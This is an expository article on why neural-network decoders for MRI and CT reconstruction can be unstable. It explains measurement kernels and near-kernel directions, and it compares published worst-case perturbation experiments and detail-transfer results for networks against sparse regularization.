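# Instability of learned decoders for linear inverse problems: the role of the measurement kernel

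## The inverse problem, the kernel and trained decoders

A linear inverse problem is the task of recovering a signal from measurements that depend on it through a known linear map. The best-known examples come from medical imaging. An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients of a slice through the body, and a CT scanner records how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many straight lines. Software then computes the image from these measurements. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to do this computation. Some of these networks return very different images for nearly equal measurements. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traced this behaviour to the signals that the linear map sends to zero or almost to zero.

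### Measurements that do not determine the signal

Write the unknown signal as a vector x with N entries; for an image, that is one entry per pixel. The measurements form a vector y with m entries, and

y = Ax + e.

Here the measurement operator A is an m × N matrix and e is noise. The entries may be complex numbers, as they are in MRI. The task is to recover x from the known A and y.

The kernel of A, also called its null space, is the set of all signals z with Az = 0. For any such z, linearity gives A(x + z) = Ax + Az = Ax, so x and x + z produce the same data even without noise. Conversely, if two signals produce the same noiseless data, A maps their difference to zero, so the difference lies in the kernel. The signals that fit noiseless measurements y of x are therefore x plus any element of the kernel, and y gives no basis for choosing among them.

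The dimension of the kernel is N minus the rank of A. The rank cannot exceed m, so with fewer measurements than unknowns, the kernel has dimension at least N − m.

An invertible A, whose kernel contains only the zero signal, can cause much the same trouble. The singular value decomposition shows why. It supplies perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … in the space of signals, perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the space of measurements, and numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values, such that

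A uₙ = σₙ vₙ.

A rescales each direction uₙ separately by σₙ. If the signal contains uₙ in the amount cₙ, the data contain vₙ in the amount σₙcₙ + eₙ, where eₙ is the noise component along vₙ. Dividing by σₙ undoes the measurement and gives cₙ + eₙ/σₙ. The noise is unchanged when σₙ is 1 and becomes a hundred times larger when σₙ is 0.01. When σₙ is 0, the division is impossible and uₙ lies in the kernel.

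In practice, a very small singular value is hardly better than a zero one. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a generalized null space, spanned by the directions with singular values of at most 1/τ, where τ is the largest acceptable noise amplification. Dividing by the singular values recovers the part of the signal outside this space while keeping noise amplification below τ, but the part inside it has to come from prior knowledge about the object. If every nonzero singular value is above 1/τ, the generalized null space is just the kernel. The term "near-kernel direction" covers the same idea more loosely and refers to a large signal difference z for which Az is small, whether or not A has a nontrivial kernel.

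Deblurring is the usual example of an invertible A with this defect. A blurred photograph has as many pixels as the sharp one, so A is square and may well have an inverse. But blurring multiplies each spatial frequency of the image by its own factor, which is tiny for fine patterns. Under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels, stripes that repeat every four pixels keep about 0.7% of their amplitude. Two sharp photographs that plainly differ by such stripes therefore look almost identical after blurring. Recovering the stripes requires multiplying their frequency component by about 140, which amplifies the noise at that frequency by the same factor. Such a matrix is called ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value is many times its smallest.

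### MRI and CT in numbers

The standard model of MRI applies the discrete Fourier transform to the image and keeps only some of the coefficients. Keeping fewer of them shortens the scan. In a typical case given by Gottschling and colleagues, an image of 256 by 256 pixels has N = 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that keeps 25% of the Fourier coefficients has m = 16,384 measurements. The kernel then has dimension 65,536 − 16,384 = 49,152. It consists of the images whose Fourier coefficients are zero at every measured frequency.

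The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, so every nonzero singular value of this A equals 1. Near-kernel directions still exist outside the kernel itself, because a signal can have nearly all its energy at unmeasured frequencies and a little at measured ones. Gottschling and colleagues constructed an example, a small tumour-like spot with almost no low-frequency content, for a scan that samples mainly low frequencies. The spot has norm 0.4 and its measurements have norm about 0.0056, a ratio of roughly seventy to one.

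The second standard case is CT with few viewing angles, which reduces the radiation dose. Each row of A now computes an integral along one X-ray path. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Jin, McCann and colleagues, 2016) uses images of 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 unknowns, and a detector of 729 pixels. A thousand viewing angles give 729,000 measurements, more than the number of unknowns, but fifty angles give only 36,450, so the kernel has dimension at least 225,694.

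CT also has small singular values, even with a full set of angles. Applying the X-ray transform and then its adjoint (back projection, which smears each measurement back along its line) weights each spatial frequency ω by 1/|ω|. Inversion has to amplify the fine detail to restore it, which also amplifies the noise.

### Decoders and how they are trained

A decoder is any map Ψ from measurements to signals. The measurements don't determine the signal's kernel component, so a decoder that returns a plausible image must fill it in using an assumption about which signals occur. The set of signals a decoder is meant to recover, such as brain images, is its model class. In older methods, the assumption is explicit. Sparse regularization, for example, looks among the signals that fit the data for the one with the fewest or smallest coefficients in a fixed transform. A learned decoder gets its assumption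 from training examples.

The usual training set consists of K pairs (Axⱼ, xⱼ), each a signal together with its measurements. Training adjusts the weights of the network Ψ to make

(1/K) Σⱼ ½‖Ψ(Axⱼ) − xⱼ‖² + λJ(Ψ)

as small as possible. The term J is optional. It may penalise large weights, for instance, and the number λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. Some designers also add noise to the measurements Axⱼ. The optimisation problem is generally not convex, so there is no guarantee of reaching the true minimum. What one can normally expect from training, as Gottschling and colleagues put it, is a small training error: ‖Ψ(Axⱼ) − xⱼ‖ ≤ δ for every pair in the set and some small δ.

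With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising the squared error gives a decoder that returns the average of all signals compatible with y, weighted by how probable they are. This decoder is an instance of what the survey *Learned iterative networks* (Hauptmann and Öktem, 2026) calls the Bayes estimator. The squared error compares images with images. The operator A enters it through the inputs Axⱼ and whatever the designer has built into Ψ, and there is no separate term for the kernel or the singular values.

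Real training pairs are hard to obtain. For low-dose CT, one would have to scan the same patient twice, at high and at low dose, and then align the two images. Supervised training in CT therefore commonly relies on simulated data, as Hauptmann and Öktem report. Jin and colleagues used reconstructions from the full set of angles as the ground truth and discarded most of the angles to make the inputs. They trained on 475 images in each of their two synthetic experiments.

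Learned decoders differ considerably in how much of A the designer builds in. Direct inversion builds in none of it, so the network has to learn everything. AUTOMAP, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2017) presented in *Image reconstruction by domain transform manifold learning*, takes this approach. It feeds the raw sensor values through fully connected layers, which learn the inverse transform from examples, and then through convolutional layers that refine the image. The fully connected layers make the network large. For a fully sampled image of 128 by 128 pixels, the first weight matrix alone has about 537 million entries.

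Post-processing simplifies what the network has to learn. In FBPConvNet, designed by Jin and colleagues, a classical formula called filtered back projection first turns the CT data into a crude image full of streaks, and a convolutional network then removes the streaks. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) describes the formula as a fixed first layer; the later layers only have to predict the difference between the crude image and the true one. On images of patients, with simulated measurements from 50 angles, FBPConvNet reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.8 decibels, compared with 25.2 for an iterative method based on total variation, a form of sparse regularization, and 13.5 for filtered back projection alone. The network took less than a second per image, while the iterative method took about seven minutes. These results explain the interest in such methods.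 On synthetic ellipses, however, whose flat regions suit total variation, the iterative method reached 27.7 decibels and FBPConvNet 23.8.

Unrolled networks use A repeatedly. A classical iterative solver alternates between moving the current image towards agreement with the data and pushing it towards the assumed structure. An unrolled network runs a small, fixed number of these rounds and puts a trained network Λₖ in place of the second step:

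xₖ₊₁ = Λₖ(xₖ − tA\*(Axₖ − y)),

where xₖ is now the image after k rounds, t is a step size and A\* is the adjoint of A. The correction A\*(Axₖ − y) is always perpendicular to the kernel. Whatever the final image contains along the kernel therefore comes from the trained steps or from the starting image. *Near-Exact Recovery for Tomographic Inverse Problems via Deep Learning* (2022) describes a CT network of this type with only five rounds, which uses filtered back projection instead of A\* and matches the precision of solvers that typically need hundreds or thousands of iterations.

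Generative priors do not require paired training data. A generative model learns from images alone to produce similar ones, and a reconstruction algorithm then searches its possible outputs for one whose measurements fit y. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps, can also serve as priors if the algorithm corrects the image towards y during those steps. Because A is used only during reconstruction, one trained model can work with several measurement operators.

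### What "stable" means

The natural gauge of a decoder's sensitivity is a ratio: how far the output moves, divided by how far the input moved. For a measurement y and a distance ε > 0, the local Lipschitz constant is

L(Ψ; y, ε) = sup ‖Ψ(w) − Ψ(y)‖ / ‖w − y‖,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all measurements w with 0 < ‖w − y‖ ≤ ε. A local constant of 5 means that a change of 0.01 in y, if ε allows a change that large, moves the output by at most 0.05. The global Lipschitz constant L(Ψ) is the supremum of the same ratio over all pairs of distinct measurements, wherever they lie, so no local constant exceeds it. For a linear decoder the two coincide. A network is nonlinear and may be almost flat around one measurement and very steep around another, and only the local constant registers the difference.

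Gottschling and colleagues call a decoder stable if small perturbations of y produce small changes in Ψ(y), and unstable if certain small perturbations produce large ones. By this definition, one damaging direction is enough to make a decoder unstable, even if most noise of the same size does little harm.

The definition contains no threshold, so researchers have to choose one. Bhadra and colleagues, for example, require the ratio to stay below a tolerance fixed in advance. In infinite-dimensional spaces, there is a sharper distinction between continuous and discontinuous inverses. Hauptmann and Öktem point out that the classical notion of ill-posedness loses its meaning in finite dimensions. Every linear inverse between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous, so the useful question is how large its Lipschitz constant is. A stable decoder is not necessarily accurate, since one that returns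 a black image for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

As an example with two unknowns, let A map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.01·x₂). Its singular values are 1 and 0.01. A is invertible, so its kernel contains only the zero signal, and its inverse multiplies the second coordinate by 100. The signals (1, 0) and (1, 1) are a distance 1 apart, but their measurements, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), are only 0.01 apart. The difference between the signals, (0, 1), is therefore a near-kernel direction. If the factor 0.01 were 0, the second axis would be the kernel and both signals would give the measurement (1, 0).

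Suppose a training set contains both signals, each paired with its measurement. A decoder with zero training error must then map the measurement (1, 0) to the signal (1, 0) and the measurement (1, 0.01) to the signal (1, 1). Its output moves by 1 when the measurement moves by 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

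## Experiments on trained networks

If a decoder correctly reconstructs two signals with nearly equal measurements, its output must change quickly between those measurements. Only experiments can establish how quickly a given network's output changes and whether it changes faster than that of older methods. The usual experiment is a search for a worst-case perturbation, a small change to the measurements or the image that damages the reconstruction as much as possible.

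A large change in the image shows that the decoder is sensitive, but linking that change to the kernel also requires calculating its effect on the measurements. Let e be the change in the measurements and d = Ψ(y + e) − Ψ(y) the resulting change in the image. If d is large and Ad is small, d is a near-kernel direction. When the decoder's images fit the data exactly, a small e can only cause a large d along such a direction, because AΨ(y) = y and AΨ(y + e) = y + e, so Ad = e. If the images miss the data by at most ρ, then ‖Ad‖ is at most ‖e‖ + 2ρ. A network with a large misfit may therefore also produce image changes for which Ad is large. These changes contradict the data, and the kernel does not explain them.

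### The stability test

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, designed the best-known search of this kind. It starts from an image x with noiseless measurements y = Ax. The aim is to find an image perturbation r that makes

Q(r) = ½‖Ψ(y + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

large. The reference image p is either the original reconstruction Ψ(y) or the true image x. The first term grows as the new reconstruction moves away from p. The second penalises the size of r, and the number λ > 0 sets the balance between them.

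The 2019 preprint of the study, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, gives the procedure for climbing Q. Finding the global maximum is out of reach because Ψ is nonlinear, so the procedure looks for a local one by gradient ascent with momentum. From a small random r₀, it repeats

sᵢ₊₁ = γsᵢ + η∇Q(rᵢ),  rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ + sᵢ₊₁,

where η sets the step length and γ, which was 0.9 in all the reported runs, carries over most of the previous step. The gradient is

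∇Q(r) = A\*∇g(y + Ar) − λr, with g(u) = ½‖Ψ(u) − p‖².

Backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients during training, computes ∇g. The CT experiments use filtered back projection instead of A\* because good values of γ and η were otherwise hard to find.

The procedure has no stopping rule, so the number of iterations also controls how strong the perturbation becomes. One network required 2,000 to 6,000 iterations and another only 12 to 24. The team chose λ separately for each network, from 0.001 to 20, after trying several settings, and showed results for the final ones. The test can therefore prove that a network is unstable, but a failed search doesn't prove stability because the settings may have been poor.

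The gradient formula also determines what kind of perturbation r the search finds. Like the corrections in an unrolled network, A\*∇g is perpendicular to the kernel, so in the MRI experiments r has no kernel component except what remains of the random start. With a single receiver coil, A preserves the length of any vector perpendicular to the kernel, so r is not a near-kernel direction. The kernel can affect the result only through the network's response to r.

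### Six networks and their artefacts

Antun and colleagues tested six networks that differ in design, scan type and sampling rate.

| Network | Type | Scan | Sampling | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | direct inversion | single-coil MRI | 60% of Fourier coefficients | brains, with noise added to the measurements |
| DAGAN | post-processing | single-coil MRI | 20% | brains |
| Deep MRI | unrolled | single-coil MRI | 33% | hearts |
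| MRI-VN | unrolled | MRI with 15 coils | 15% | knees |
| Ell 50 | post-processing | CT | 50 viewing angles | synthetic ellipses |
| Med 50 | post-processing | CT | 50 viewing angles | patients |

Ell 50 and Med 50 are both the FBPConvNet of Jin and colleagues, trained on different data sets. Most of the trained weights came from the networks' designers, but the team trained DAGAN from the published instructions and MRI-VN at 15% sampling, whereas its designers had used 25% and 33%. The measurement kernel was therefore larger than in MRI-VN's original use.

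The search found damaging perturbations for four of the networks. For Deep MRI, the team kept three perturbations of increasing size. The smallest was invisible, but the reconstruction contained false structures that someone reading the image could not easily dismiss as unphysical. The largest was still almost invisible, but it distorted the reconstruction so badly that a clinician would probably reject it. The artefact from the smallest perturbation remained after Gaussian noise was added.

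The AUTOMAP experiment used a brain image with a small heart symbol added and perturbed the measurements directly. As the perturbation grew over four steps, the heart faded from the reconstructions and then disappeared. The reconstructions looked noisy, which is common in MRI, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that a detail was missing. For MRI-VN, a barely visible perturbation produced substantial misleading artefacts. Med 50 was only moderately unstable, even though the CT operator is harder to invert stably than the Fourier transform. The conditioning of the full transform alone therefore doesn't predict which networks fail.

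These results are presented as images. The "almost invisible" perturbations have no common scale across the four networks, and the published comparisons do not give the ratio of output change to input change. Changing the choice of p for AUTOMAP also produced visibly different artefacts, and the preprint's text is inconsistent about which choice belongs to which set of images.

As a control, Antun and colleagues ran sparse regularization on the same perturbed data. For single-coil MRI and CT, they combined total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, with shearlets, a transform suited to edges, and fixed the parameters for each type of scan. For the 15-coil scans, they used a wavelet transform and allowed a misfit of 0.01. The perturbations had little or no visible effect on these reconstructions, and the team concluded that the instability came from the networks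 and not from ill-conditioning of the inverse problem. But they had designed each perturbation for a network and never searched for one that would damage the sparse method. The control therefore shows that a stable answer existed for those inputs, without measuring the worst case for sparse regularization.

The test also did not measure Ad. The damage to Deep MRI's images is still likely to lie near the kernel, because an unrolled network repeatedly corrects its image towards the data. If the final image fits the perturbed measurements well, the argument at the start of this section applies. AUTOMAP makes no such correction and can return an image that does not fit its input, so its failure may have a different cause.

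### An early result in limited-angle CT

Two years earlier, Huang, Würfl and colleagues had found similar failures in CT scans that cover only part of the usual range of angles (*Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, 2018). Their network was a U-Net, a convolutional design that processes an image at progressively coarser scales and then returns it to full resolution. It was sensitive to Poisson noise, the random variation in the number of X-ray photons that reach the detector. The images looked free of artefacts, but the paper reports anatomical structures in the wrong place, with the skin shifted by up to 1 cm. Retraining with simulated Poisson noise reduced the problem, but the network remained vulnerable to designed perturbations. However, *Yixing Huang*, a research page from the group's university, FAU, describes the same network's results on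 clinical data with 120 degrees of coverage as very impressive.

Limited-angle CT can be expected to have near-kernel directions because each missing viewing angle removes a line of spatial frequencies. The scan therefore records very little about edges with certain orientations, and moving such an edge changes the data only slightly. The displaced skin fits this explanation, although the reported results do not include a calculation of how much the displacement changes the data.

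Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, raised two objections to treating the result as evidence about networks in general. First, robust recovery of some parts of a limited-angle image is provably impossible for any method. Second, the designed perturbations changed the network's input image in a way that does not correspond to measurement noise. More recently, *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography* (2024) offered a mathematical explanation of why deep learning can be robust even for this scan.

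### Attacking the sparse method too

Genzel and colleagues also changed the design of the comparison. They searched for damaging perturbations of sparse regularization by the same procedure they used for networks. For each signal x₀ and noise level η (here a bound on size, no longer a step length), they solved

maximise ‖Ψ(Ax₀ + e) − x₀‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η,

with the ordinary Euclidean norm. A hard bound on e replaces the penalty in Q, so every method faces perturbations of the same maximum size. The search again follows the gradient, with several random starts, and keeps the worst perturbation it finds.

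The sparse method was total variation minimisation. Its output is the solution of an optimisation problem, so it has no explicit formula to differentiate. The team therefore wrote out the steps of an iterative solver as one long computation and differentiated through them. They had to use fewer iterations than usual because of memory limits and accumulating errors, and they compensated with a good starting point.

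This baseline was tuned generously. In the experiments with one-dimensional signals and handwritten digits, the method's permitted misfit was the exact noise level η. Grid search set the regularization strength for the larger images, and for the synthetic ellipses the search used the test images themselves. A real scanner operator would not have this information. The networks used a fixed set of weights for all noise levels, though they were trained with random noise added to the measurements.

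The tests covered more than 25 networks. The table gives average relative errors in percent for total variation, a post-processing U-Net, and ItNet, which is an unrolled network whose trained step is a U-Net. Perturbation sizes are relative to the norm of the noiseless measurements.

| Images and perturbation | Total variation | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D signals, none | 0.00 | 2.53 | 0.45 |
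| 1D signals, worst case found, 1% | 3.36 | 4.49 | 1.80 |
| 1D signals, worst case found, 6% | 17.21 | 18.27 | 16.42 |
| Digits, none | 15.32 | 9.79 | 2.47 |
| Digits, worst case found, 10% | 50.85 | 25.08 | 18.06 |
| Ellipses, none | 0.44 | 2.94 | 1.45 |
| Ellipses, worst case found, 1% | 4.34 | 5.70 | 4.21 |
| Ellipses, worst case found, 8% | 20.72 | 20.41 | 18.98 |
| Ellipses, Gaussian noise, 8% | 5.52 | 3.72 | 2.50 |
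| Knees, none | 8.39 | 8.18 | 7.08 |
| Knees, worst case found, 2.5% | 12.96 | 9.84 | 9.20 |

The 1D signals are piecewise constant, which suits total variation minimization. With 100 random measurements of 256 unknowns and no noise, total variation minimization recovers the signals exactly, but the networks do not. As the perturbation grows, the methods' errors become similar. The ellipse experiment is closer to MRI and uses about 17% of the Fourier coefficients of a 256 by 256 image. An 8% perturbation raised the error by 17 to 20 percentage points for all three methods, or about 2.2 to 2.5 points for each point of noise. This amplification is modest, and the networks do no worse than total variation minimization.

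Random noise caused far less error than designed perturbations of the same size. Genzel and colleagues called this gap comparable for networks and total variation, which is true in percentage points. But the designed perturbation caused 7.6 times the error of Gaussian noise for ItNet and 3.8 times for total variation, largely because ItNet performed better than total variation under random noise.

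On real knee images, the networks' error curves look especially flat, with a 2.5% perturbation raising the U-Net's error only from 8.18% to 9.84%. These curves measure distance from the true image, so they can understate how far a reconstruction moves when its error is already large. If the U-Net's reconstruction moved perpendicular to its existing error, it would have moved by √(9.84² − 8.18²), or about 5.5% of the image norm, which is more than three times the rise in error. The same calculation gives about 9.9% for total variation, so the comparison still favours the network.

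The artefacts also differed from those reported by Antun and colleagues. At the highest noise level, the networks added false ellipses to the ellipse images. Total variation produced the same ellipses when given ItNet's perturbed measurements. In a CT version of the experiment, the ellipses were already visible after filtered back projection, before the network had processed the image. Genzel and colleagues inferred that the perturbations had put real features into the data, which a decoder that fits the data should reproduce. Perturbations designed for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

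One further experiment came close to testing the role of the kernel. The knee experiment in the table used Fourier samples along 50 radial lines. Genzel and colleagues then switched to the original setup of fastMRI, a public dataset and competition for fast MRI reconstruction, which omits whole parallel lines of Fourier coefficients. Designed perturbations now produced line-shaped artefacts with both total variation and a network, even though the scan kept more data (23% instead of 17%). The team attributed the artefacts to the new sampling pattern, which leaves vertical image features more closely aligned with the kernel. This explanation is plausible, and changing A is the right way to test it. But the underlying images and their noise also changed, and the team did not measure the alignment, so the result only suggests that the kernel matters for both kinds of decoder.

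In a separate test, the team attached a digit classifier to the output of each decoder and searched for perturbations that changed the predicted digit. As the perturbation grew, classification accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero for every decoder, though the example reconstructions still looked like the correct digit. A stable decoder therefore offers little protection if an automated diagnosis system that uses its output is easy to fool.

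### Multi-coil MRI

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, extended the comparison to multi-coil MRI, the usual setup in clinics. They used fastMRI data at fourfold acceleration, which keeps about a quarter of the Fourier coefficients. They compared a U-Net and VarNet, an unrolled network that was then the state of the art on fastMRI, with wavelet-based sparse regularization. A fourth method, ConvDecoder, fits an untrained network to the measurements of a single scan, so only the network's structure serves as the prior.

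For each of ten knee images, the team designed a separate perturbation against each method and applied every perturbation to all four methods. Each perturbation had a Euclidean norm of at most 8% of the measurements' norm. To find the perturbations for the trained networks, the team used projected gradient ascent, which takes a step along the gradient and then scales the perturbation back to the permitted size.

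For the sparse method, they avoided differentiating through a solver. Write F(x, y) for the quantity that sparse regularization minimises, the misfit to y plus a weighted sum of wavelet coefficients. The team minimised

F(x, Ax₀ + e) − β‖x − x₀‖²

over the image x and the permitted perturbations e at the same time. The first term favours an image that the sparse method would accept for the perturbed data. The second favours one far from the truth. They then discarded x and ran ordinary sparse regularization on Ax₀ + e to see the actual effect.

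All four methods lost quality steadily as the perturbation designed for each grew. The perturbations designed for the U-Net affected the sparse method relatively mildly, as Antun and colleagues had found for their networks. Those designed for the sparse method damaged it significantly but affected the U-Net only mildly. Replacing the wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform made little difference to the sparse method's vulnerability.

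ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and sparse regularization, and VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warned against ranking the methods by these curves, because the searches solve nonconvex problems by different procedures and one may have come closer to the true worst case than another. They tuned the sparse method's parameters on the fastMRI data but did not adjust them separately for each noise level, which Genzel and colleagues had allowed. They also did not compare the damage with the kernel, so their attacks establish only that the methods are sensitive.

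### What is left of the dispute

The three sets of results contradict each other less than their conclusions do. Antun and colleagues showed that certain published networks fail on inputs that sparse regularization handles well. Darestani and colleagues confirmed that perturbations designed for a network transfer poorly to the sparse method, but also showed that the sparse method has damaging perturbations of its own. Together, the results refute the general claim that networks are fragile where sparse methods are robust.

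One possible defence of sparse regularization is that its errors come from the implementation rather than the method. Its stability guarantees apply to a suitable minimiser with suitable parameters, under conditions on A. A solver that stops early, or a regularization strength that suits clean data but not perturbed data, may fail where the ideal method would not. Genzel and colleagues reduced this concern by tuning the baseline closely, and they still found substantial errors. The defence is stronger for the multi-coil experiment.

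Another reply is that, at high acceleration, the measurement operator A may be so badly conditioned on the images of interest that no accurate method can be stable. An attack that damages every method then shows that the problem is difficult, but is little evidence about sparse regularization in particular. The line artefacts in the fastMRI setup support this reading, since they affected both total variation and the network. But the same reasoning applies to networks, so it also weakens any argument that their failure under the same A comes from learning.

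Differences in training are another likely source of the disagreement. Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier test had been trained on noiseless data, and when they trained one of their own unrolled networks without noise, it broke down under perturbations of about 15%. Noiseless training can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP's training data contained noise, according to Antun and colleagues. A direct comparison is also hard because the networks differ in architecture and data processing.

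A network's robustness also depends on the size of the noise. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) distinguishes in theory between very small noise, under which networks often fail to deliver highly accurate solutions, and high noise, under which they can be very robust relative to the noise level. The table above includes a low-noise example. On ellipses without noise, total variation had an error of 0.44% and ItNet 1.45%. A perturbation of 0.5% raised these to 2.51% and 2.81%, so total variation, the more accurate method, lost more accuracy. This trade-off is likely for any decoder accurate enough to separate signals with nearly equal measurements, because its output has to change quickly between them.

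These experiments tested networks from about 2017 to 2020. VarNet and ItNet are unrolled networks, a design still in wide use, but neither comparison included a generative prior like those diffusion models now provide. Darestani and colleagues left generative priors out because no one had yet applied them to MRI. Genzel and colleagues expected such methods to be about as robust as the networks they had tested, because generative methods usually make more use of A, but their error curves do not test this prediction. A worst-case search is also harder for a diffusion-based decoder because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and the decoder starts from random noise. Two runs on identical measurements may therefore differ, and an experiment has to separate that variation from the effect of the perturbation.

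### Small structures

A decoder can also fail by responding too little. Antun and colleagues added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images and checked whether the networks reproduced them. These additions were small but clearly visible, unlike the tiny perturbations of the stability test.

Ell 50 lost every added detail, which is not very surprising because it was trained only on ellipses. DAGAN blurred the symbols substantially, and MRI-VN blurred them moderately, in line with its general difficulty with fine detail. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP were not trained on such symbols either, but Deep MRI preserved them well, even at 25% sampling instead of the 33% used in training, and AUTOMAP reproduced the heart when there was no perturbation.

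The two networks that preserved the symbols were also among those badly damaged by tiny perturbations. Across their tests, Antun and colleagues found that networks that were very stable in one respect tended to be very unstable in the other. They called both failures instabilities, but a decoder whose output does not reflect a visible change is stable but inaccurate. Whether such a decoder could have done better depends on how strongly A records the added detail, which the test did not quantify.

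Darestani and colleagues ran a similar test with a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels, moved across the image. The error depended on the square's position for both trained and untrained methods. VarNet and sparse regularization, for example, did worse when the square lay in a dark region. The team then measured the error around real abnormalities in 22 annotated knee images. VarNet had the smallest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and sparse regularization, the same order as for overall image quality. These results suggest that networks with better overall image quality also recover small details better on average. A low average error can still include serious omissions. In one fastMRI challenge image, all the participating networks missed a meniscus tear.

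### Changes of scanner, anatomy and sampling pattern

Worst-case perturbations are rare by construction, but a hospital may change its scanner or protocol at any time. Such a change is not chosen to damage a particular network, but it can be large, so poor results after it need not mean that the decoder is steep.

The third finding of Antun and colleagues is that some networks perform worse when given more measurements. They tested five of the networks with more or fewer measurements than in training, excluding AUTOMAP because its input size is fixed. For Ell 50, they kept every k-th of 1,000 viewing angles, with k from 2 to 30, which leaves between 500 and about 33 angles. Reconstruction quality fell as the number of angles rose, more steeply than for any other network. Med 50 and DAGAN also became worse with more data, MRI-VN stopped improving, and only Deep MRI kept improving as a classical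 method would.

The kernel cannot explain this decline. Adding measurements to an existing set can only shrink the kernel or leave it unchanged, so the extra data make the problem easier. More plausibly, the post-processing networks had learned to correct the artefacts of one sampling pattern and kept applying the same correction when the artefacts changed. The decline still matters considerably in practice, because some MRI machines let the operator choose the sampling rate for each scan. Antun and colleagues concluded that a hospital might need a separately trained network for every setting.

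Darestani and colleagues studied changes in the images themselves. They trained or tuned all the methods on fastMRI knees and tested them on 18 knee volumes from a Stanford dataset, which had slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm and used a different scanning technique. Every method did worse, by a similar amount on the structural similarity index, and their ranking stayed the same. It is surprising that sparse regularization lost about as much as the other methods, because it depends on the original dataset only through a few parameters. VarNet was particularly sensitive to the lower frequency resolution of the new data, which the team corrected by hand before the comparison. Without that correction, VarNet, the best network, would have looked much less robust.

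Training on knees and testing on brains, or the reverse, gave much the same result on average. But on some brain images, the networks trained on knees left aliasing, the overlapping ghost images that undersampling creates. Sparse regularization leaves these artefacts with or without a change of anatomy, and ConvDecoder did better. In single-coil MRI, the crude image A\*Ax differs from x only at unmeasured frequencies, so the aliasing error A\*Ax − x lies entirely in the kernel. To remove it, a network must fill in the missing component from what it learned about knees, which may not fit a brain. The reconstruction can therefore be wrong along the kernel even if the network responds smoothly to small changes. With several coils, the operator is more complicated, but the network still depends on learned structure wherever the data are weak.

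The team also collected the 100 images, out of 995, on which a fifth network did worst. All four methods lost a similar amount of quality on them. These images had less of their energy at the low frequencies, which the scan samples fully, and more at the high frequencies, where it skips many lines. The share of energy at high frequencies is a rough measure of how much of an image the scan leaves unrecorded, and a high share made reconstruction harder for both the sparse method and the networks.

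## False details and the limits on accuracy

Even a stable decoder can produce false details. Gottschling and colleagues show four trained networks, two for MRI and two for microscopy, whose reconstructions contain hallucinations, which are realistic structures absent from the true images, even though the measurements had no noise. Hallucinations also occur in clinical scans. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated scans, but 84.8% had new artefacts. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes resembled lesions, but other scans confirmed that there were no lesions.

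These cases show that false details occur, but not where they come from. A short calculation shows how the kernel can cause them.

### Detail transfer

Let d be a detail, such as a lesion, that barely affects the measurements: ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ for some small δ. Suppose that the decoder Ψ has Lipschitz constant at most L and recovers the image x + d well:

‖Ψ(A(x + d)) − (x + d)‖ ≤ δ.

Theorem 4.1 in the 2023 revision of *The troublesome kernel* concerns the same image without the detail. For every noise vector e with ‖e‖ ≤ δ,

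‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

In other words, the decoder adds the detail to an image that does not contain it. Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer.

The proof uses the identity Ax + e = A(x + d) + (e − Ad). The vector e − Ad has norm at most 2δ, so Ψ(Ax + e) lies within 2Lδ of Ψ(A(x + d)). By assumption, Ψ(A(x + d)) lies within δ of x + d, and the result follows from the triangle inequality.

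The tumour-like spot described earlier has norm 0.4 and measurements of norm 0.0056. With δ = 0.0056 and L = 5, the bound is about 0.06. If a decoder this stable recovers an image with the spot, it must therefore also draw most of the spot when it reconstructs the same image without it. L must be about 35 before the bound reaches 0.4 and permits a correct reconstruction. A decoder with such a large L may tell the two images apart, but only because its output changes sharply when the measurements change by as little as 0.0056.

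If d lies exactly in the kernel and there is no noise, every decoder returns the same image for x and x + d, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

The theorem uses a single δ for the decoder's error, the size of Ad and the noise. If the three have separate values, the same proof gives the bound t + L(‖Ad‖ + ‖e‖), where t is the decoder's error on x + d. Trained networks often have errors of several percent of the image norm, so the guarantee is weak for details smaller than that.

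Exchanging the two images turns the false positive into a false negative. A stable decoder that recovers x will remove d from x + d. The decoder makes one error or the other depending on which image it has learned to recover.

A second part of the theorem is that a network which transfers the detail always exists. This adds little, because the proof uses a network with zero weights that returns x + d for every input. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training produces detail transfer.

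### Two planted details

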